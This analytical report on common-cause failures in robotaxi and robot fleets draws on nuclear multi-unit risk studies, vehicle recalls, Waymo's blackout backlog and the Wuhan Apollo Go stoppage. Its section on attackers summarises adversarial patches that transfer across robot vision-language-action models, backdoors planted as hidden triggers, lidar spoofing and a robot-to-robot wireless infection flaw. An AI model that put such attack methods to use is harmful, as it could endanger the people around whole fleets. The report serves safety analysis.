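The nuclear industry's equivalent of a crash rate is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage a reactor's fuel. Analysts have traditionally calculated it for one reactor at a time (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026, *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*). An early exception was a 1983 study of two reactors at Seabrook in New Hampshire, although the owners never finished the second.

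A safety goal for each reactor does not limit the risk of the whole site, which grows with the number of reactors. If the goal is at most one damaged core in 10,000 years, six reactors that just meet it will together average one damaged core about every 1,700 years. The goal also does not account for how often several cores are damaged at once, when emergency crews have the most to do.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three melted down. Hydrogen from reactor 3 then exploded in the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* concludes that reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect one another significantly. Simultaneous accidents can also strain shared systems and emergency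 resources, because several reactors may need the same pump or crew at once.

Cooper and Kuritzky describe the first attempt by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to calculate the combined risk of a whole site, in this case one with two nearly identical reactors. The team first listed events that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes, high winds and loss of outside power. It then looked for other links: shared resources, connected systems, identical components, physical closeness, common staff or procedures, accidents that spread, and hazards that damage similar equipment in both reactors.

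The team gave each relevant link a coupling factor, which is roughly the probability that the second reactor suffers the same failure as the first. They used 0.2 for most common-cause failures, but 1 for those in very large groups of components, such as parts of the cooling-water system. They also used 1 for some operator actions, such as restoring outside power, and assumed that some types of earthquake damage would always occur at both reactors.

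For each combination of failures that could damage the first reactor's core, the frequency of damage to both cores is

f × s × (c + q − cq).

Here f is the frequency with which that combination damages the first core, and s is the frequency of initiating events that affect both reactors divided by the frequency of those that affect the first. The coupling factor is c, and q is the probability that the second core is damaged independently. The last term avoids counting the overlap twice. For example, if f is one in a million per year, s is 0.5, c is 0.2 and q is 0.001, both cores are damaged about once in 10 million years. Without the coupling, it would be once in 2 billion years.

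The study estimated that, with both reactors running, the frequency of damage to both cores was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in about 77,000 years. The figure for one reactor was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 8,000 years. Roughly one in ten accidents that damage a given core would therefore damage the other as well. If the reactors were independent, core damage at both in the same year would be about 800 times less likely.

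Earthquakes account for 53% of the two-reactor figure, loss of cooling water for 25%, loss of outside power for 14%, wind for 6% and fire for 2%. A trigger's frequency is a poor guide to its share. The most severe earthquakes are very rare, but any that damage one core damage both. Loss of outside power is much more common, but when it damages one core, it damages the other as well in at most about 5% of cases.

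The coupling factors are deliberately cautious estimates because records of failures across reactors are scarce. The study also models the plant as it was in 2012, without the backup equipment that US plants added after Fukushima. The one-in-ten ratio is therefore uncertain, and it applies to two reactors that share few systems, while robotaxis share far more.

### Which parts suit robot fleets

TARAM's method of multiplying by fleet size is easy to apply to robots and autonomous vehicles. Including the machines a company plans to build would show, before they enter service, how much they would add to the expected harm from a defect.

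TARAM's treatment of design errors also suits shared software. A design error is always present, so the FAA tells analysts to use the frequency of another event in the chain that leads to the accident. For a car that misreads an unusual road layout, that frequency would be how often the fleet encounters the layout.

The crew term is harder to apply to driverless cars. Pilots respond differently from one another, so if crews fail in 1% of emergencies, the crashes are spread across the fleet. Driverless cars in a fleet share one program. If it fails in 1% of emergencies because it cannot handle one kind of junction, every car that has an emergency at such a junction fails. Remote assistants are not as independent as separate crews, because many simultaneous calls can overload them. A fleet version of TARAM would need a conditional probability that rises with the number of simultaneous failures.

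An operator that can fix a software defect in two days exposes people to it for far less time than an aircraft maker that needs eight months. TARAM's limit on expected harm until the fix is in place would therefore work well for robots, though the operator would also have to count any harm caused by the update itself.

But each update also weakens the service record. When a fault has never occurred, the FAA allows analysts to estimate its frequency as 0.693 divided by the hours in service. A fleet of 4,000 cars running 15 hours a day would need about 115 days without the fault to bring that estimate down to one per 10 million hours. An operator that changed the software every month and restarted the count each time would never reach that figure. Restarting from zero is too strict when most of the code stays the same, but hours on the old version are no evidence about a defect that the new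 version introduced.

The FAA's guideline values don't apply to robotaxi fleets, because they measure deaths in aircraft accidents and would leave out the harm from blocked streets. Grounding also works differently, because an airliner is normally on the ground when its airline takes it out of service, whereas an order to stop every robotaxi immediately could itself block the streets.

The nuclear industry's list of links between units is more useful for fleets than its coupling factors. The NRC team could examine a few hundred combinations of failures for two reactors, but a fleet of 1,000 cars has almost 500,000 pairs, so it is more practical to count the cars that each trigger could stop. Fleet analysts should also have more data on some triggers than nuclear analysts do, because cities have power cuts far more often than severe earthquakes.

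## The same software defect in every unit

A shared defect causes a failure after someone introduces it, testing fails to catch it, an update copies it to every unit, and some condition eventually triggers it.

### From one mistake to a whole fleet

A defect can enter in ordinary code, when an engineer writes an instruction that is wrong in some rare case. It can enter in a trained model, which learns its behaviour from examples, so no single line of code is at fault. It can also enter in a map that shows a closed ramp as open, or in a settings file, which changes how a program behaves without changing the program. The best-known failure from a settings file happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty one and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike had a program for checking such files, but a bug in that program let the faulty file through.

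Tests miss a defect when they don't include its trigger. If a car encounters the trigger once in a million miles on average, a million test miles still have a 37% chance of missing it. After release, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day will encounter it about once every 30 hours.

An over-the-air update, which the company sends through the mobile network or wifi, copies the defect exactly to every unit. On US recall forms, companies state what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. This can be a few percent for a badly made part, but it is 100% in all the Waymo, Tesla and Jeep recall reports discussed below.

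The harm before a repair depends on how often units meet the trigger. Suppose each of N cars meets it λ times a day on average and fails every time. The company recognises the pattern after k failures and needs R more days to repair the fleet. The expected number of failures is then about

k + NλR.

Suppose each car encounters the conditions that trigger the defect once every 10,000 days on average, the company recognises the pattern after five failures (k = 5), and the repair takes another 30 days (R = 30). With 3,000 cars, recognition takes about 17 days and the fleet has 14 failures in total. With 20,000 cars, recognition takes two and a half days, but the fleet has 65 failures. A larger fleet exposes the defect sooner but has more failures while engineers work on the repair.

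If the trigger is part of every unit's daily routine, λ is high and the defect appears across the fleet within hours or days. Units fail one at a time or in small groups when the trigger is local, such as a particular kind of road closure, because λ is low. Four US recalls include both kinds of trigger.

| Recall | Units | Fault | First sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance, 2021 | 11,728 | False collision warnings and braking | The morning after release | Began within two days of release |
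| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, 2025 | 24,238 | Loss of drive power on the move | Complaints from 10 October | Interim fix by 17 October |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus still signals stop | About a week after wide release | Complete eight weeks after the first known failure |
| Waymo and freeway construction, 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into construction zones | 11 April 2026, in a system dating from 2022 | Complete eleven weeks later |

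### Updates that caused failures within days

Tesla's fault was in the link between two computer chips, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. When a car woke from a parked mode in which one chip sleeps, the chips could lose contact. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could register negative speeds for other vehicles, so the car might brake for no reason. A test that started with the car already awake would have missed the fault.

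Tesla released the update late on a Saturday to customers who had early access to its driver-assistance software. Complaints arrived on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it either switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking or restored an older version. By evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will, and they released a corrected version on Monday after testing it overnight. Tesla received 39 reports, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes.

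Engineers were able to respond quickly largely because the defect appeared when cars woke from parked modes. Cars do this all the time, and the complaints began just after an update, so engineers knew where to look. The emergency measure left some cars without automatic emergency braking until the corrected version arrived.

The Jeep fault was more dangerous. After an update, incomplete messages between the car's communications unit and its hybrid drive controller could make the controller restart while the car was moving, causing a loss of power without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) lists 111 customer-assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 service records that the manufacturer, FCA US, thought might be related. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

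These records began on 10 October, but FCA US did not open its investigation until 14 October, the day US and Canadian regulators contacted it. By then, NHTSA alone had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US stopped the power losses by changing its backend systems while it worked on a permanent repair.

The affected Jeeps left the factory between February 2023 and June 2025 without this defect. FCA US had to search its update records to find them, because build dates could not show which cars had installed the update. A safety assessment of the car as built would have been correct only until the car installed the update. The Jeeps' drivers could steer to the roadside, but a driverless car with the same fault would have to get there by itself or stay in the lane until someone moved it.

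### Defects that waited for a local trigger

An update also introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, but the fault could appear only when a car was waiting for a school bus. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing the feature and the new predictions separately could easily have missed the fault.

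Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known failure was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus that still had its stop arm out. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. If all 3,067 cars drove every day, that is one citation for about every 13,000 car-days. A single test car would have had to drive daily for about 35 years, on average, to receive one. Many failures probably went uncited, so the true interval between failures is shorter, but it is probably still far too long for a test of one car to reveal the fault.

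Twelve citations spread over seven weeks look like independent failures, although the same code produced all of them. An analyst who counted them by day would find almost no correlation between cars. Cars with the same defect can fail on different days because they encounter the conditions that trigger it at different times, so a low daily correlation does not show that the failures have separate causes.

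When the trigger for a shared defect is concentrated, many cars can fail on the same day, as happened with the construction-zone fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives dates for 13 events, 12 of them on two days. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

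Seven cars are about 0.2% of the recalled units, but most of the fleet was nowhere near those cones, so the failure rate among cars that passed them must have been much higher. Human drivers might also follow one another into a closed lane, but each has at least some chance of reading the cones differently.

The recall covers versions of the driving system going back to March 2022. For most of that time the fault could do little harm, because Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in November 2025. A company can trigger an old defect by sending its cars somewhere new, even if the code stays the same. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links Waymo's expansion to a series of situations that its cars were not prepared to handle.

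### Robots that share a base model

Robots from different makers can also share defects if they are built on the same foundation model, a large network trained on many tasks and often on data from many kinds of robot. Each manufacturer then fine-tunes the model, training it further for its own machine. Many of these networks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When NVIDIA released its GR00T N1 model for humanoids in March 2025, it listed Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Mentee Robotics and NEURA Robotics among the developers with early access.

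*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot system into four layers and places update pipelines, training data and connections to shared models in the outermost one. Rival companies' robots can have these in common and so form one fleet that nobody manages as a fleet. This makes a shared defect harder to recognise. If five companies each need five failures to see a pattern, as many as 20 failures could occur without any of them noticing it.

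Models with different names can share parts. OpenVLA, an academic model, and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, both contain a version of SigLIP, a Google image encoder that turns pictures into numbers for the rest of the network. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Embodied AI* that weaknesses in such encoders propagate to all the systems built on them. "All" is probably too strong, because developers often train the encoder further along with the rest of the model, which makes the copies differ and may remove some weaknesses.

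Engineers can measure how much two robots' failures overlap by testing both on the same scenes. If each robot fails on a share p of the scenes, and r is the correlation between their failures, then the second robot fails on a share p + r(1 − p) of the scenes where the first fails. With p = 5%, unrelated robots would share 5% of their failures and identical robots would share all of them. If they shared 40%, r would be about 0.37, which is large enough to account for most of the variance in the number of failures, even in a small fleet.

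Published measurements deal mainly with adversarial inputs, which are images or objects designed to make a network fail. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of printed patterns that disrupt vision-language-action models, found that most earlier patterns were too closely fitted to one model to work on others. The study's own pattern targets image features that the models share, and it worked on fine-tuned versions and on models whose design the attacker did not know. A pattern designed to disrupt one robot can therefore disrupt robots that run other models, but it will not always do so.

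There is less evidence about ordinary errors in robots, and the closest large comparison uses language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 of them for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more closely correlated between models that shared a provider or an architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. If robot models follow the same pattern, a manufacturer that switches suppliers may get a model that shares more of the old one's errors than expected.

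The 60% figure is weak evidence about robots, because a robot's failures depend on its body as well as its network. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same action can have very different results depending on a robot's pose, what it is touching and what the objects are made of. The same misreading of a scene might make a small arm drop a cup and a humanoid lose its balance. That would be a common-cause failure with two different modes, and the two manufacturers might never connect the two incidents.

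### An attacker as the trigger

Feng and colleagues observe that a laser pulse aimed at a robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, can cause the same misperception as an unlucky reflection. The two may affect a single robot in the same way, but the difference matters greatly for a fleet because reflections occur at random, while an attacker can choose the time, the place and sometimes the number of units. If an attacker can reach many units at once, a defect that would have appeared once a month can appear across the fleet in an afternoon.

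Identical units also lower the cost of an attack per robot. Finding a flaw takes about as much work whether one robot has it or 10,000 do. If that work costs $100,000, it comes to $10 per robot across a fleet of 10,000. Attackers have long favoured the most widely used office software for the same reason, but a hacked robot can injure someone.

Open base models may make attacks even easier. In Li and colleagues' table of adversarial attacks on machine vision, 20 of the 29 attacks assume that the attacker has full access to the target network. Even if a manufacturer keeps its fine-tuned model secret, anyone can study the published model it started from. How much this helps an attacker depends on how much of the original survives fine-tuning. Publication also helps defenders, because outside researchers can look for the same weaknesses and report them.

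An attacker can also plant the defect. Li and colleagues describe backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a trained model that activate malicious behaviour. The model can behave normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor for the same reason they miss a rare road layout. The difference is that the attacker has chosen the trigger so that testers will not think of it.

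An attack through a network connection can reach units anywhere, whereas an altered road sign can affect only the vehicles near it. The update system is the most valuable target because it already has permission to change the software in every unit.

Robots can also pass an infection to one another. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless functions of several robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including four-legged models and humanoids. An intruder within radio range could take control of a robot, which could do the same to other Unitree robots nearby without further human help. The researchers did not report an actual outbreak. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

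Such an infection grows if each infected robot comes within range of more than one vulnerable robot, on average, before someone repairs it, and dies out if the average is below one. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of three others before being repaired. If all three have the flaw, the number of infected robots roughly triples at each step. If only a quarter of robots have it, the average is 0.75 and the outbreak fades. A robot dog in a private house may never come near another, so the danger is greatest in warehouses, laboratories and trade shows, where many robots of the same make stand close together.

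### One repair for every unit

Shared software also lets a company correct every unit at once, which is not possible with human drivers. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict all 3,791 driverless-capable cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

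Cars that share a defect can have fewer failures in total than cars with varied software, because the defect has to be discovered only once. Suppose ten companies each run 2,000 cars on their own software, each program has one defect of the same kind, and each company recognises its defect after five failures. The ten companies will have 50 failures before they have all recognised their defects, while one company with 20,000 identical cars and one such defect will have five. If the repair takes equally long in both cases, the same number of failures will occur during it, so the single fleet will have fewer overall. Its only disadvantage is that the largest possible event could involve 20,000 cars instead of 2,000. Software diversity is therefore most useful against defects that could affect every car at once, and less useful against those that cause scattered, minor failures.

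The argument holds only if the repair works. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus fault on 17 November 2025, and believed that the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, when an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had put an appropriate fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Because the update took twelve days to reach every car, some cars in the November incidents may still have been running the old software.

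In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether a software update had adequately fixed their school-bus violations. Most of the incidents under examination happened after Waymo had finished the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements can be true if a later update fixed whatever the first one had missed. The later incidents may also have had a different cause, since more than one fault can make a car pass a school bus.

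Incidents also continued after the construction-zone repair. Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June 2026, but between 1 October and 9 November its cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Days after the California ban, it issued two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

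Each of those recalls appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. A Waymo software recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 units, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A single mistake or repair therefore reaches nearly four times as many cars as it did eighteen months earlier.

In all these cases Waymo could restrict its cars much faster than it could fix their software to handle the situation. Keeping cars off a road takes a change to a map or a setting. A lasting repair requires finding the cause, changing the software and testing the result, and the change can introduce new defects. By the end of November 2026 Waymo had corrected the fault with police hand signals, but it was still working on the closed-lane fault and its cars were still off the freeways.

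## Losing a shared service: network links and remote helpers

Cars whose software is working as intended can also stop together when they lose something they all depend on. In San Francisco in December 2025, a blackout led Waymo's cars to send more requests for help than the company's staff could answer. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped one evening, apparently because they had lost contact with the company's servers.

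### What a robotaxi gets from outside

A robotaxi steers, brakes and avoids collisions with its own sensors and computers. It gets map updates, dispatch and remote assistance over a mobile data connection. Robotaxis generally store a detailed map on board, so a car that stops receiving updates can keep driving, but its map won't show recent road closures. Dispatch assigns trips and sends cars to depots to charge. A car that loses dispatch can finish its current trip but then has no destination.

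Seven US companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only information and advice, for example about an unusual road closure. Most of the others do much the same. The car sends a question, a helper approves its plan or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether the manoeuvre is safe. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 had used it only in training.

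Waymo and Zoox design their cars to pull over without help if the connection fails. Nuro says in its letter only that the car will "automatically come to a safe state", and doesn't specify where it will stop. Motional's cars may move to a safe position or stay in one, depending on the road.

A car can also have a good connection but no remote helper free to answer. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe in that case too, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights in San Francisco waited for an answer. A fallback triggered only by a lost connection doesn't help a car in a long queue for a helper, because its connection still works.

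### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote helper and waits for a reply before proceeding.

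Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The company detected dark traffic signals from noon, and its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm it began calling cars back because some of its facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

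The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo objects that the count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, and that it is not always clear whether a car needed help.

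KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. There were 1,593 stops, an average of just under two for each of the 829 cars. A car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed would probably be counted among both the stops and the 7,000 crossings. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, which matters more than their number. The cars were stuck for about 80 hours in total if the stops averaged three minutes, or about 800 hours if they averaged thirty.

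Cars still on the streets when the service was suspended had to cross the same dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking place. Incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

A second queue formed on Waymo's phone line for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, stopped cars delayed an ambulance, fire crews and buses. Mayor Daniel Lurie later said that he had phoned Waymo's co-chief executive to ask her to get the cars off the road immediately, and that the company had complied (San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026)).

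The blackout may also have slowed each answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* reports that a Waymo spokesperson said two days later that the blackout's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In its filing to the commission, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests and did not mention the network. Both explanations can be true, because a poor connection makes each request take longer, so the same staff can answer fewer.

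### How a backlog of stopped cars grows

A small rise in requests can quickly overwhelm the staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars each request help once an hour and 20 helpers take one minute per request. The helpers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so a car seldom waits for one.

A blackout then raises the rate to three requests an hour for each moving car. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, twice as many as the helpers can answer. But a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the backlog eventually stops growing. That happens when the number of moving cars, M, satisfies

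3 × M = 1,200,

which gives M = 400. The other 400 cars are waiting. Because the helpers answer 1,200 requests an hour, each car waits 400/1,200 of an hour, or 20 minutes.

More generally, let N be the number of cars, λ the requests per hour from each moving car, and C the number of requests that the helpers can answer per hour. If Nλ is greater than C, then N − C/λ cars are waiting, and each waits N/C − 1/λ hours. The table applies these formulas to the 800 cars and 20 helpers.

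| Requests per hour from each moving car | Cars stopped for help | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 13 | About 1 minute |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The helpers keep up below a threshold of 1.5 requests an hour. A manager who watched only average response times would have little warning before the backlog began. At three requests an hour, about 90 cars are waiting after five minutes and about 250 after twenty. Recovery is slower. If the rate drops back to one request an hour when 400 cars are waiting, the helpers need about 40 minutes to clear the backlog, because new requests keep arriving.

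If each moving car makes three requests an hour, 20 helpers can keep only 400 cars moving, however many the company has on the road. If the company parks the other 400 before the backlog forms, the same number of cars carry passengers and hardly any are stuck. If it has 1,600 cars on the road with the same staff, 1,200 are waiting for help at any time, and each wait lasts an hour.

Real backlogs could be worse, because stopped cars create problems for other cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Helpers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute on a car that is still blocked by another.

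A car can also reduce the helpers' load by resolving its own question while it waits. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, this happens with the vast majority of requests. If staffing relies on this, there may be too few helpers when cars cannot resolve their own questions. At dark traffic signals the cars waited for a person, so the helpers' work could have risen much faster than the number of requests.

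### How many helpers there are

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), published in February. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, close to the ratio of one to 40 in the example. In a letter to Senator Markey sent the same day, Waymo treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the letter gives both numbers. About half of the agents are in the United States and half are in the Philippines. The 70 include a specialist team that handles collisions and the police, so fewer are available for routine questions.

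The agents work as a pool and take requests from any car whose question they are trained to answer. Pooling lets agents across the network help with a surge in San Francisco, but it could also make a car in Phoenix wait longer because of a blackout in another state. If one of the four centres fails, the others take over its work, but this doesn't protect against a shortage of agents at all four.

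None of the other six companies gave a headcount in its letter, though May Mobility described its team as relatively small. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The ratio of helpers to cars means little without that figure. One agent for 43 cars is plenty if each car needs a minute of help a day, but far too few if each needs help every ten minutes.

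The senator's office pays more attention to transmission delay, which ranged from about a tenth of a second to at least three-tenths, depending on the company. It also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, whose connection takes a quarter of a second each way. Such delays could matter if they give a helper an outdated view of a busy street, but they are negligible compared with a wait of several minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the helpers' location had made no difference in the blackout. He is probably right about delay, since moving every helper to the United States would have saved a tenth of a second each way.

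The published figures do not fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings of dark signals had needed an answer and a third had come in the busiest hour, agents would have received about 2,300 requests in that hour. At a minute per request, 70 agents can answer 4,200 an hour. Calls from other cities would have used some of the remaining capacity, but other factors probably contributed. Answers may have taken much longer than a minute at gridlocked junctions, the cars may have sent many requests about congestion as well as signals, or fewer qualified agents may have been on duty in December than in February. Waymo could settle the question by publishing hourly request counts and response times for that evening.

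### Whether the cars or the company failed

Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the proposal to redefine safety for autonomous vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake with thousands of robotaxis on the road.

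Waymo describes a similar mechanism but puts more weight on the scale of the blackout, which it called a novel challenge. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. At the March hearing, its representatives apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication with the city.

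The timeline partly supports Koopman's criticism. Waymo knew of dark signals five hours before the surge, and 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, long enough for the backlog in the queue example to reach more than 90% of its final size. There was also an earlier warning about the emergency phone line. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response, according to SFMTA, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

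Suspending service at the first dark signal, though, would have taken the cars off the road during an afternoon when people had fewer other ways to travel, and the cars coped for most of it. Traffic lights also fail quite often somewhere in a large city, so a company that suspended service each time would rarely operate. A better rule would be to start withdrawing cars when the helpers' workload passes a set level, before a backlog forms. Zoox's letter describes a similar approach, in which the company monitors how busy its helpers are in real time and can add staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

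Koopman's distinction between software and management is also less clear than it sounds, because software determines when a car requests confirmation. A rule that is harmless in a fleet of 50 cars can overwhelm the staff in a fleet of 800, even though each car behaves exactly as before. Waymo came close to saying this when it wrote that it was refining the confirmation rules "to match our current scale".

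Most of Waymo's announced fixes reduce requests for help or anticipate them. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and lets them cross junctions with dead signals while making fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added.

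In the queue example, marking the region lowers λ and extra staff raises C. Lowering λ is cheaper and takes effect in every connected car at once, but it means fewer second checks on the cars' judgment of junctions. Cars then rely more on their own software, which may share a defect with the rest of the fleet. Marking also helps only in blackouts. An earthquake or heavy smoke could cause every car to send a different kind of request, and a car that has lost its connection may not receive the marking.

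### When the connection itself fails

Cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had already stopped in San Francisco streets after losing contact with their servers. On 18 May 2022 Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes, according to internal records that WIRED described that summer. Cars sat in the street, and staff couldn't see where they were or use the system for moving them aside. On 28 June nearly 60 cars stopped over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a server. Cruise's fleet was small at the time and ran mostly at night, when the streets were quiet.

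A larger failure occurred in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped on major roads and elevated expressways, some of them in fast lanes (TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026)). The police said the next morning that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. A traffic officer in a video said at least 100 cars were affected, but that figure did not come from the police statement, and the cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported the failure.

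"System failure" could refer to the servers, the network or the software in the cars. Most of the evidence for a lost connection comes from the press. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that about 30 minutes after one passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Apollo Go's customer service also blamed network abnormalities (EVMagz). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown between the cars and the company's backend system, not to a fault in the driving software. Ifeng Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days after the stoppage, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response and made them stop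 where they were.

Baidu does not appear to have published a cause. In prepared remarks on the May earnings call, its chief executive, Robin Li, referred to "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not mention Wuhan (Baidu, 2026). Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which covers the August results, does not mention a cause either.

A lost connection is the most plausible explanation, because it accounts for cars stopping on different roads at about the same time and is consistent with the messages to passengers. But a faulty instruction or map update from the servers could also have stopped the cars while the connection was working. A second mobile network would protect against the failure of the first, but not against a faulty instruction or update.

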